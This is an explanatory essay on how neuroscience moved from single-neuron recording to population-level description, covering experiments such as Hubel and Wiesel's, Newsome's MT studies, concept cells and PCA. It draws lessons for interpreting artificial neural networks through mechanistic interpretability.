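# Single-neuron and population-level description in neuroscience, and what the record implies for interpreting artificial networks

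## Neurons, units and the levels at which a network can be described

Neuroscientists have used two approaches to explain behaviour by the activity of cells in the nervous system. One is to study neurons individually, asking what makes each one active and what the animal cannot do without it. The other is to describe how the joint activity of many neurons changes over time. The first approach is associated with the neuron doctrine, which Hardcastle (2017) summarises in *Neuron doctrine* as the view that neurons are the basic units of the nervous system and that understanding what they do is enough to understand the brain.

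The same choice arises with artificial neural networks, the programs inside chatbots and image recognisers. Their builders can look up every number in them and still not know how they work. Whether taking apart a living or artificial network reveals what it computes depends a good deal on what counts as revealing it.

### Neurons, spikes and rates

A neuron collects signals from other neurons through branching fibres called dendrites, combines them in its cell body, and sends the result down a long fibre called the axon. The junction where an axon meets the next neuron is a synapse. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, typically receives input through thousands of synapses, and a Purkinje cell in the cerebellum through more than 100,000, according to *Theoretical Neuroscience* (Dayan and Abbott, 2000).

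At rest, the voltage inside a neuron is about 70 millivolts lower than outside. Inputs raise or lower this voltage. If they raise it past a threshold, a feedback process in the membrane produces a spike (also called an action potential), a swing of roughly 100 millivolts lasting about a millisecond. Smaller fluctuations fade within a millimetre or so, but the axon regenerates a spike all along its length, so only spikes reach distant cells. A neuron's spikes all look alike, so only their number and timing can carry information.

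Experimenters usually boil a train of spikes down to a firing rate, a term that covers three different averages. Gerstner, in *Spiking Neurons*, separates them:

- An average over time: count the $n$ spikes in a window of length $T$ and take $n/T$. This works for steady stimuli, but a fly can change course within 30 to 40 milliseconds of a new stimulus, too soon for a long count.
- An average over repeats: present the same stimulus $K$ times, count the spikes that fall in each short interval $\Delta t$ across all the runs, and divide by $K\,\Delta t$. The result follows fast changes. It cannot be what the animal itself uses, since a frog does not get to see the same fly take the same path again and again.
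- An average over neurons: count the spikes that a pool of $N$ neurons produces in one short interval and divide by $N\,\Delta t$. An animal could use this on a single occasion, but the definition assumes that the neurons in the pool are interchangeable, and real ones are not.

A tuning curve plots a neuron's average firing rate against one variable that the experimenter has chosen, such as the tilt of a bar on a screen. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use a classic example from 1982, in which Georgopoulos and colleagues found that neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys fire at different rates for different directions of arm movement. Averaging hides how a neuron's spikes vary across trials of the same stimulus. They vary because arousal and attention drift and because the cell's own machinery is partly random. The curve also leaves out what the neighbouring neurons were doing at the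 time.

### Recording and intervening

The oldest electrical method uses one fine electrode. When experimenters push the electrode through a neuron's membrane or seal it onto the membrane, it records the cell's full voltage, including fluctuations too small to trigger a spike. This is hard to do in a moving animal, so most work on behaviour places the electrode just outside the cell, where a spike measures only about 0.1 millivolts and the smaller fluctuations can't be detected. Arrays of many electrodes can record hundreds of neurons at once. Calcium imaging is an optical method that relies on calcium flowing into a neuron when it fires. Experimenters load the cells with a molecule that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, then film them through a microscope. The glow outlasts the spike and blurs its timing, but a single film can record thousands of cells.

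Recording many neurons at the same time saves time and also shows how their activity varies together on a single trial. A laboratory that records a hundred neurons one after another can average each neuron's responses but cannot measure this shared variation.

To find out what a neuron's activity causes, experimenters have to intervene, because no recording, however large, can show it. They can lesion a part, removing or silencing it, to test whether a behaviour needs it, or stimulate the part to test what its activity can cause. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment by Vladimirov and colleagues (2018) that combined recording with both methods. Young zebrafish swim to hold their place in a current, and the experimenters imitated a current by moving stripes beneath the animal while they imaged nearly every neuron in its brain. They then used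 a laser to destroy small groups of neurons whose activity tracked swimming. As expected, the fish swam less vigorously after losing cells involved in arousal and in starting bouts of swimming. But they swam more often after losing an area thought important for swimming and posture. Benster concludes that neurons correlated with a task may or may not be necessary for it. The experimenters also stimulated small groups of neurons to map which groups appear to influence which others, which the lesions could not show.

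### Artificial networks

The artificial counterpart of a neuron is a unit. It multiplies each input by the weight of that connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists, describes the sum as a comparison between the incoming pattern and a reference pattern stored in the weights. The output is the unit's activation, which resembles a firing rate more than a spike because it is continuous and contains no timing information.

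Units come in layers. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, each layer takes its input only from the layer before. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write the activations of layer $l$ as

$$r^{(l)} = f\left(W^{(l)} r^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right),$$

where $W$ holds the weights, $b$ is a set of constant offsets and $f$ is the activation function. The weights begin as random numbers. Training measures the network's error on examples and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it, over and over. People choose the architecture, the examples and the measure of error, but nobody chooses the individual weights, which is why a finished network needs investigating at all.

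Two other designs matter for the comparison with brains. In a recurrent network the activations at one moment depend on the current input and on the network's own activations a moment earlier. The network thus has a state that evolves, much as a population of neurons does. A transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the row, the residual stream. Every layer adds to that list twice:

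$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention step brings in information from other positions, and the MLP step, a small multilayer perceptron, transforms each position separately. Because the layers change the list only by addition, an analyst can split the final list into each component's contribution.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how such networks compute their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural study, which looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs. The basic procedure, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), is to break the network into pieces, describe what each piece does and then check the descriptions. Many of the field's results are circuits, which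 are subsets of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. Researchers have not settled what the pieces should be, since single units often respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who worked on vision at MIT in the 1970s, complained that neurophysiology described the behaviour of cells without explaining it. He proposed separating three questions one can ask about any information-processing device. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision (Marr, 1982), works through them for a supermarket cash register.

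The top level describes what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers and shops expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles and paying for each should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr points out that these conditions define addition.

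The next level down is the algorithm, together with the way it represents its inputs and outputs. A register can hold numbers as decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when a column exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical implementation, which for the register means wires and transistors. The same algorithm can run on quite different hardware, such as a child with a pencil. A task can also usually be done by several algorithms, even after the representation is fixed.

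The boundaries between the levels are less firm than the cash register example suggests. Six years earlier, Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had described four levels, with adders and multipliers on their own level between the transistors and the algorithm. In a trained network, no engineer set the boundaries, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that neural networks blur the algorithm into the implementation. The questions at each level can still be separated. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give one example claim per level for a language model. The claim about the problem is that the model can complete sentences grammatically. The claim about the algorithm is that the model finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. The claim about the implementation is that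 a certain set of units encodes the subject's number.

Marr also held that research should start at the top level, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. One can doubt this strategy and still accept that answering a question at one level does not answer the questions at another.

### Three things "recovering function" can mean

When people say that analysing a network's parts recovered its function, they may mean that they can now predict what the network will do, that they have located the parts a given behaviour needs, or that they can now state the algorithm. Barez and colleagues sort their field's methods along similar lines, into those that establish what a model does, where the relevant information is, and how the computation produces the behaviour.

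Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can predict its output exactly by computing each step by hand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a trace of these steps the straightforward explanation. The trace amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but it is neither concise nor illuminating.

An adder shows how far prediction and location together can fall short. Take two machines that add four-digit binary numbers, so that the columns stand for ones, twos, fours and eights. The first works as a child does. Each column adds its two digits $a_i$ and $b_i$ to the carry $c_i$ from the column on its right, and passes on a new carry,

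$$c_{i+1} = (a_i \text{ and } b_i) \text{ or } \left(c_i \text{ and exactly one of } a_i, b_i\right).$$

The second machine works out every column's carry at once, directly from the input digits, instead of passing carries from column to column. The fours column, for instance, gets a carry if both twos digits are 1, or if exactly one twos digit is 1 and both ones digits are 1. Engineers build adders of both kinds. On Marr's account, the two machines run different algorithms, because he places the distinction between serial and parallel at the algorithmic level.

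The two machines give the same answer for all 256 possible sums, so anyone who can predict one can predict the other. We can then lesion each machine by cutting the wire that brings a column its carry, so that the column always receives 0, and test every sum again.

| Carry wire cut | Sums spoiled, either machine | 7 + 1, carries passed along | 7 + 1, carries worked out at once |
|---|---|---|---|
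| into the twos column | 64 of 256 | 6 | 10 |
| into the fours column | 96 of 256 | 4 | 12 |
| into the eights column | 112 of 256 | 0 | 0 |

In both machines, cutting a wire spoils exactly those sums that needed the carry it transmitted. A lesion study that scores each sum as right or wrong would correctly show which sums depend on which wire, but its results would be the same for both machines, so it could not distinguish their algorithms. A complete list of necessary gates would be longer for the second machine, but it still would not describe the algorithm.

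The wrong answers do distinguish the two machines. With the fours wire cut, the first machine gives 4 for 7 + 1, because the lost carry never reaches the eights column either, while the second gives 12. Marr wrote that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when deprived of critical information. But an investigator can interpret these answers only after thinking of both algorithms and working out what each would do when damaged.

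Real networks can be worse than this, because several algorithms may fit even when the investigator tests the inside directly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 (and is the sum digit when adding two single binary digits). The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the units of each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing the activations had the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 places between them.

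It is unclear how far this applies to large models. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations as the network grew, but fewer as they trained it on more logic gates at once, up to four. This suggests that a network with more to compute allows fewer explanations. Some of the extra explanations may also reflect real redundancy, with the network computing XOR in several overlapping ways. They also accept that an explanation that predicts and controls the network may be good enough for some purposes even if it isn't the only one. However, such an explanation isn't enough to establish which algorithm the network runs.

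Nor does the right algorithm have to be among the candidates. Sharkey and colleagues discuss a small transformer trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. It does not carry in either of the ways above. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, represents the angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two numbers through the identity

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

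An investigator who went in looking for carry wires would have found none.

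## What recording from single neurons explained

The neuron doctrine began as an anatomical claim that each neuron is a separate cell. In the late nineteenth century Camillo Golgi, whose silver stain made whole neurons visible, believed that they fused into one continuous net. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain and concluded that they were separate. Electron microscopy confirmed Cajal's view in the 1950s by showing a gap between one neuron and the next.

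The anatomy does not settle what neurons do. Bricks are separate objects too, and nobody explains a bridge by asking what each brick represents. The functional claim, that the single neuron is also the unit in which the brain does its work, gained ground as electrodes let physiologists record one cell at a time. Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), stated it as five dogmas:

1. To understand the nervous system, look at how cells interact, rather than at anything larger or smaller.
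2. Sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as they can.
3. Each sensory neuron has a trigger feature, the pattern that sets it off. Development and experience match these features to regularities in what the senses receive.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of a very large number. Each represents something about as complex as the meaning of a word.
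5. Rapid firing in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow called these dogmas speculative, and they go well beyond the claim that neurons matter. If the last two are right, an experimenter who finds the right cell can read off part of what the animal perceives, but only part, because a scene would take several neurons, as a sentence takes several words. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces a stronger wording of the first dogma, in which an account of the signals a cell sends and of its responses to other cells is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors what the cells are doing, but objected that such an account leaves out his top level, which covers what the system computes and why.

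### The frog's retina and the cat's cortex

Much of the evidence for the dogmas came from vision. Earlier physiologists had probed the frog's retina with small spots of light and sorted its output cells by whether they fired when the spot came on, went off, or both. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, suspected that spots were the wrong stimulus. They laid the frog on cork under a moist cloth, which keeps it still, and put an aluminium dome in front of its eye. They used a magnet to slide objects around the inside of the dome while recording from single fibres of the optic nerve.

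Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. One group responded to sharp edges, moving or still, a second to small dark objects with curved outlines, a third to moving edges, and the last to dimming. Fibres in the second group fired when a dark object about 3 degrees across or less entered their patch of the visual field, and went on firing if it stopped there. They did not respond to a long straight edge, or to a colour photograph of grass and flowers waved in front of the eye. The fibres responded well when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when the experimenters fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

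In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalled that he and Keffer Hartline, who had both worked on the same cells, at first believed little of this. The recordings do show that the retina processes the image heavily before sending anything to the brain. But they don't justify the name "bug perceiver", because the frogs were not hunting and nobody tested whether a frog without these fibres would miss a fly.

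In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded 303 cells in 40 anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. The cells were in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Hubel and Wiesel mapped each cell's receptive field, the region of the retina or visual field where a stimulus can change the cell's firing. In the retina these fields are round, with a centre and a surround that have opposite effects on firing. In the cortex the opposing regions lay side by side with straight boundaries, so a cell responded best to a bar or edge at one particular tilt. Turning a bar by more than 5 or 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

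Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of the cells as simple, meaning that a map of a cell's opposing regions roughly predicted its response to other shapes. The other 70 were complex. A typical complex cell also preferred one tilt but responded to the bar anywhere within its field, and maps made with spots did not predict this. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell adds up inputs from cells whose round fields lie in a row, and that a complex cell adds up inputs from simple cells that prefer the same tilt. This suggested how the preferences of cells at one stage could arise from those of cells at the stage before.

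### Scoring a neuron against a monkey

A neuron's preference for tilted bars does not show that the animal uses that neuron to see them. The most thorough attempt to connect neurons' preferences to what an animal sees used motion. In the middle temporal area (MT), a region of the monkey's visual cortex, more than 90% of neurons fire more for one direction of motion than for others. William Newsome and colleagues trained monkeys to watch a patch of flickering dots, a fraction of which moved together in one of two opposite directions while the rest jumped at random. The monkey reported the direction by moving its eyes to one of two lights. The experimenters called the fraction of dots moving together the correlation, and lowering it made the task harder.

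Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, describe three experiments with this task. They first injected a toxin that destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of MT. The monkey then needed 3 to 8 times as much correlation in the affected half of its visual field. It did as well as before in the other half, and still judged the tilt of a stationary grating normally. It recovered within a week. In another monkey, they destroyed all of MT on one side. The deficit faded only partly, so other routes can partly make up for the loss of MT.

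The second experiment compared single neurons with the animal. The experimenters counted a neuron's spikes on each two-second trial and imagined an "antineuron", identical except that it preferred the opposite direction. An observer who saw only these two counts would choose the direction of whichever was larger, and would be right with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(R_{\text{preferred}} > R_{\text{opposite}}),$$

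where the two $R$s are spike counts drawn from trials with motion in each direction. Repeating this at every correlation $c$ gives a performance curve for the neuron, to set beside the monkey's. Both fit the form

$$p(c) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the steepness and $\alpha$ is the threshold, the correlation at which the observer is right about 82% of the time.

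Newsome, Britten and Movshon (1989), in *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*, reported that most neurons were at least as sensitive as the monkeys. Of the 60 neurons in their sample, 76% had thresholds within a factor of two of the animal's. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, extended the comparison to 216 neurons in three monkeys. Neuronal thresholds averaged 1.19 times the monkey's, and for 109 neurons the performance curves of neuron and monkey were statistically indistinguishable.

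It is tempting to conclude that the monkey listens to a handful of cells. The trouble is that a monkey with thousands of MT neurons ought to beat any one of them by averaging. Whether it can depends on how far the neurons' random fluctuations are shared. If $N$ neurons each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\rho\right].$$

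With $\rho = 0.1$, even an unlimited pool does no better than ten independent neurons. Britten and colleagues therefore left open whether the monkey relied on a few independent neurons or a much larger pool with partly shared noise. Later analyses favoured the larger pool, because a single MT neuron's fluctuations only weakly predict the monkey's choice on a given trial. The neurons also had an advantage in the comparison, because the experimenters matched the position, size, speed and direction of the dots to each cell's preferences.

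In the third experiment they passed a weak current through the electrode on half the trials. Neighbouring neurons in MT prefer similar directions, so the current boosted one direction's signal. They tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30, and at 29 of those the monkey chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. At one site, the current had the same effect as making another 20% of the dots move that way. Two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferences, and stimulating them biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions.

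These experiments are among the strongest evidence in neuroscience linking a physiological property to a judgement. They show that the monkey uses the direction signals in MT, but not that any single neuron affects its judgement, because the current drove clusters of neurons and the lesions removed even more.

### Concept cells

Barlow's fourth dogma predicts that cells far from the eye respond to things rather than shapes. Neuroscientists had long argued over such cells under various names. Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* lists William James's pontifical cells, Jerzy Konorski's gnostic cells, Lettvin's grandmother cells and Barlow's cardinal cells.

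The best candidates came from eight people with epilepsy, in whom surgeons had placed electrodes to find where their seizures began. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used these electrodes to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In a morning session, they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, they showed three to eight different versions of each picture that had produced a response.

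The recordings contained 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and the rest from small clusters of neurons whose activity the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. One neuron fired for seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for none of the other 80 pictures, which included photographs of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name, which have no visual feature in common.

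Quian Quiroga and colleagues nevertheless rejected the idea of one cell per concept. Some of the signals responded to two different people, and the patients had seen only a tiny sample of the things they knew. The ease of finding the cells is also evidence against the idea. Suppose a person can recognise 10,000 things and each neuron responds to only one. Fewer than 1 neuron in 100 would then respond to any of 94 pictures, but 64 of the 343 single neurons did. The experimenters chose some of the pictures after interviewing the patient, which would raise the expected share, but hardly to the nearly one in five they observed. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues made a more careful version of this argument in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* and estimated that each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 things.

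Barlow's version has a further problem. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally still see and recognise pictures normally. Quian Quiroga and colleagues therefore suggested that the cells help turn what someone sees into a lasting memory. If so, the cells are as selective as Barlow expected but aren't the basis of perception.

### How experimenters measure a tuning curve

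All of these findings rest on tuning. Britten and colleagues describe how they measured a neuron's tuning curve for direction in MT:

1. While the monkey stares at a fixed point, advance the electrode and show moving bars or dots until a neuron responds. Isolate its spikes from those of its neighbours.
2. Find the neuron's receptive field with a moving bar, and mask the rest of the screen.
3. Find its preferred speed by listening to the spikes over a loudspeaker.
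4. At about that speed, show dots all moving together in eight directions, 45 degrees apart, in random order. Repeat each direction 5 to 10 times.
5. For each direction $\theta$, average the spike counts $n_k(\theta)$ over the $K$ repeats:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(\theta).$$

The eight averages, often with a smooth curve through them, are the tuning curve. Its peak is the neuron's preferred direction. The experimenter has already made several choices that the curve does not show.

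### What the curve can hide

When experimenters plot a neuron's response, they choose which stimulus to vary, and they may miss the one that matters to the cell. Hubel and Wiesel had little success showing spots to cortical cells until one fired at the line of shadow cast by the edge of a glass slide in their projector, as The Scientist's *A Serendipitous Shadow Brought the Brain's Visual Pathways to Light* recounts. Lettvin and colleagues made the general point with the example of a man who reports on clouds to a weather station. He responds to light, but anyone who tries to learn his code by flashing lights at him will fail.

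Even when experimenters choose a variable well, a neuron may be responding to another that varies with it. In ordinary moving dots, each small patch moves in the same direction as the whole pattern, so a tuning curve for direction can't show which of the two motions a neuron follows. *Dissociation of Neuronal and Psychophysical Responses to Local and Global Motion* (Hedges, Gartshteyn and colleagues, 2011) separated them and found that MT neurons followed only the local motion, while people mostly saw the global motion. A neuron that responds to combinations of variables, a property called mixed selectivity, can also look untuned to each variable considered separately.

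The sample of cells can also be biased. An electrode outside the cell picks up large, active neurons most easily, and a neuron that stays silent during the search may never enter the sample. Hubel and Wiesel reduced this problem by showing patterns continually as the electrode advanced, which also revealed cells that were quiet at rest. Britten and colleagues screened 569 neurons to get their sample of 216. They lost most of the others because the recording did not last long enough and dropped only a few for lack of direction tuning, so the bias in MT is probably small. It could be much larger in a region where most cells do not respond to the experimenter's stimuli.

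In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that physiologists had properly sampled about 40% of the kinds of neuron in V1, and that models explained 30 to 40% of the variation in those neurons' responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 16%, leaving about 85% of V1 unexplained. Both inputs are rough guesses, and the calculation leniently counts a response as understood once a model predicts it.

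Later, Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a deep network to predict about half of the repeatable variation in monkey V1 responses to natural images, a clear improvement. But the sampling problem turned out to be real. De Vries and colleagues (2020) used calcium imaging to record nearly 60,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex without having to hunt for responsive cells one by one. When they sorted the neurons by response, the largest class did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli. Some of these neurons may have fired too little for the method to detect, and the result may not hold in monkeys, but an electrode search would have missed many of them.

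Finally, a tuning curve doesn't show what role a cell plays in a computation. A neuron tuned to motion might supply the evidence for a decision, carry the decision once made, or prepare the resulting eye movement. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that cells in the brain's eye-movement centres would reflect the monkey's choice rather than the strength of the motion. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, in the parietal cortex, closely track the decision as it forms, and many researchers thought the brain weighed the evidence there. Katz and colleagues (2016) silenced this area during a similar task and found no measurable effect on the monkeys' choices, whereas silencing MT seriously impaired them. Even components with no sensory role can show tuning, as the transistors in a microprocessor do.

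### Where single-cell findings lasted

Single-cell explanations have held up best near the senses, where only a few steps separate the stimulus from the cell. Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina*, studied retinal cells that fire for motion in one direction but not the reverse, and worked out how the circuit could do this. Light at one point, A, sends a delayed inhibitory signal towards a neighbouring point, B. When an object moves from A to B, it reaches B at the same time as the inhibition, which cancels the response. When it moves from B to A, it excites the cell before it triggers any inhibition. The explanation covers both what the cell detects and how, and physiologists can test each step because they control the input.

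Another advantage of invertebrates such as leeches, sea slugs and crabs is that experimenters can recognise many neurons by position and shape and find the same ones in the next animal. Different laboratories can therefore record from a neuron, trace its connections or destroy it, and know that their results concern the same cell. Nobody can do this in a cat's cortex, where a cell recorded in one animal has no known counterpart in another.

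Head-direction cells are a success of single-neuron recording deep in the mammalian brain. Each cell fires when a rat's head points in a particular direction, wherever the rat is. The rat varies its position and heading freely as it wanders, so the cell is much less likely to be responding to something that merely correlates with heading. If the experimenter moves the main landmark around the room, the cells' preferred directions usually turn with it by the same angle. The cells therefore have no fixed compass bearings, but the difference between any two cells' preferred directions stays constant, which a recording from one cell could not have shown.

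### Surveys of the whole brain

Until recently, each laboratory chose a brain region and looked there for the tuning it expected. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration, instead had 12 laboratories run the same task and record from almost the whole brain. Its *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) covers 139 mice, which turned a wheel to move a striped patch to the centre of a screen. The group recorded 621,733 signals in 279 brain areas, and roughly 75,000 of those signals met its criteria for a cleanly isolated neuron.

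Responses to the patch appeared first, and briefly, in the classical visual areas, consistent with the textbook account. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread. A laboratory that had looked for movement tuning in nearly any one of these areas would have found it, and could easily have concluded that the area was responsible for the movement. The recordings alone do not show which of these signals the mouse needed.

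In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani and colleagues used the same recordings to examine how specialised the neurons are. If a region contained distinct types, say one for the stimulus and one for the movement, its neurons' response profiles should form separate clusters. Among more than 14,000 neurons in 43 cortical regions, they rarely found such clusters within a region, and those they found were in primary sensory areas. Elsewhere the profiles formed a continuum. The regions did differ on average, so a neuron's location still carries information about its function. But in most of the cortex, sorting a region's neurons into types by what they respond to would impose boundaries that are not in the recordings. The result comes from a single task, and neurons that responded similarly in it might form separate clusters in another.

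## Describing a population as one state: mixed selectivity, dimensionality and manifolds

Barlow's dogmas suit neurons with narrow preferences, which most neurons in the motor cortex lack. Such a neuron has a preferred direction of reach, but its rate falls off so gradually on either side that almost any reach changes it. If $\theta$ is the angle between the reach and the preferred direction, the rate is roughly

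$$f(\theta) = b + k\cos\theta,$$

where $b$ is a baseline and $k$ is the depth of the tuning. Any rate between the highest and the lowest fits a whole cone of directions, so nobody could tell from one neuron where the arm was going.

Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, combined 475 of these neurons from two monkeys that reached from a central point to eight targets around it. They treated neuron $i$ as an arrow $C_i$ pointing in its preferred direction, gave the arrow a length $w_i$ that depended on how much the neuron's firing changed for a reach $M$, and added the arrows:

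$$P(M) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(M)\,C_i.$$

The sum is the population vector. For example, suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, each with $k = 10$ spikes per second, and the monkey reaches 30 degrees above rightward. Relative to baseline, their rates change by +8.7, +5, −8.7 and −5. A negative change reverses the arrow, so the neuron that prefers left adds 8.7 to the right and the one that prefers down adds 5 upwards. The total is 17.3 to the right and 10 upwards, which gives the correct angle of 30 degrees. If a second neuron also preferred right, the total would be 26 to the right and 10 upwards, and the angle would shrink to 21 degrees.

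The method therefore needs evenly spread preferred directions. Georgopoulos and colleagues showed that the vector is exact if the tuning curves are also symmetric about their peaks and a neuron's $b$ and $k$ are unrelated to its preferred direction. Their neurons nearly met these conditions. The vector missed the true direction by 14.6 degrees on average, and it became little steadier with samples larger than about 150 neurons. In one example it pointed the right way 160 milliseconds before the arm moved. Its accuracy depended on how they set the lengths of the arrows, with average errors ranging from about 10 to 35 degrees.

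These results show that an observer can read the direction of a reach from the population, but not that the spinal cord sums these vectors. The population vector also has the same weaknesses as the tuning curves used to build it. It will point the right way even if the neurons actually follow a muscle force that varies with the direction of the reach.

### State space and principal components

*Spaces in the Brain* describes the population vector as a low-dimensional decoding of a high-dimensional code, since it replaces hundreds of firing rates with three numbers. To get those numbers, the experimenter must decide in advance that direction is the variable of interest. The alternative is to start from the activity itself. *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* (Ebitz and Hayden, 2021) uses a state space as its basic picture, with one axis for each neuron. The firing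 rates of $N$ neurons at one moment are the coordinates of a point in this space, and the point traces a path, or trajectory, as the rates change.

An example with two neurons shows what this can add. Suppose an animal's arousal $s$ and its coming choice $d$ affect both neurons, so that relative to baseline the first fires at $s + d$ and the second at $s - d$. Neither neuron alone can distinguish high arousal from a particular choice, but half the sum of the two rates gives the arousal, and half the difference gives the choice. The two variables lie along perpendicular directions in the state space, although neither neuron encodes just one of them. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) make the same point about real recordings in *The geometry of cognition*. Separate readouts are not evidence of separate types of neuron, so they are compatible with the continuum of response profiles that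 Posani and colleagues found across most of the mouse cortex.

With hundreds of axes, nobody can look at the space directly. The usual way to reduce it is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activity varies most. Bayones and colleagues give the steps:

1. Average each neuron's rate over repeated trials, for each of $N_c$ conditions and $T$ moments. Subtract the neuron's overall mean $\bar r^i$.
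2. Measure how every pair of neurons varies together, which gives the covariance matrix

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{T N_c}\sum_{c,t}\left(r^i_c(t) - \bar r^i\right)\left(r^j_c(t) - \bar r^j\right).$$

3. Find the eigenvectors $q^k$ of this matrix, which are perpendicular directions in the state space. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ that belongs to each one is the variance of the activity along it.
4. Keep the few directions with the largest eigenvalues and compute the activity's position along each:

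$$\mathrm{PC}_k(t,c) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i^k\left(r_c^i(t) - \bar r^i\right).$$

Ebitz and Hayden apply the method to three neurons. The first component accounts for 73% of the variance and the first two for 93%, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out only 7%.

The discarded components may matter, because a component can have low variance and still be important. Suppose in the two-neuron example the arousal has a variance of 4.5 and the choice a variance of 0.5. The eigenvalues are then 9 and 1. An experimenter who kept only the first component would retain 90% of the variance but lose all information about the choice.

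One remedy is to look for the direction that best predicts a given variable, which Ebitz and Hayden call a coding dimension. In a study they describe, Cohen and Maunsell (2010) measured where population activity in visual area V4 fell along a coding dimension for attention on each trial. This position predicted how accurately and quickly the animal would detect a faint change. Averaged tuning curves cannot provide a measure for each trial.

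Populations can also preserve information that seems unstable in single cells. Bayones and colleagues discuss experiments in which monkeys felt a vibration, remembered its frequency for a few seconds and compared it with another. During the wait, many prefrontal neurons changed how they responded to the frequency. The population's state also drifted, but the frequency could still be read from it throughout. Later work found a fixed set of directions in the population's activity that carried the frequency.

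### Why neurons might mix variables

In the arousal example, mixing makes single neurons harder to interpret but gives the population no new ability, since two neurons that each followed one variable would do as well. Some mixing does add an ability. Suppose two task variables $a$ and $b$ are each either +1 or −1, and the animal should respond one way when they match and the other way when they differ. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, and its answer is the sign of $ab$.

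Suppose that some neurons encode $a$ and others encode $b$, and that a downstream neuron receives a weighted sum of their activity, $w_a a + w_b b + c$. This sum must be positive in both matching cases, and adding those two inequalities cancels the weights and leaves $2c > 0$. It must also be negative in both differing cases, which gives $2c < 0$ in the same way. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. Adding a neuron that responds to $a + b$ does not help, because its activity is already a weighted sum of the others. Adding one that responds to $ab$ solves the problem, because the downstream neuron can use it alone.

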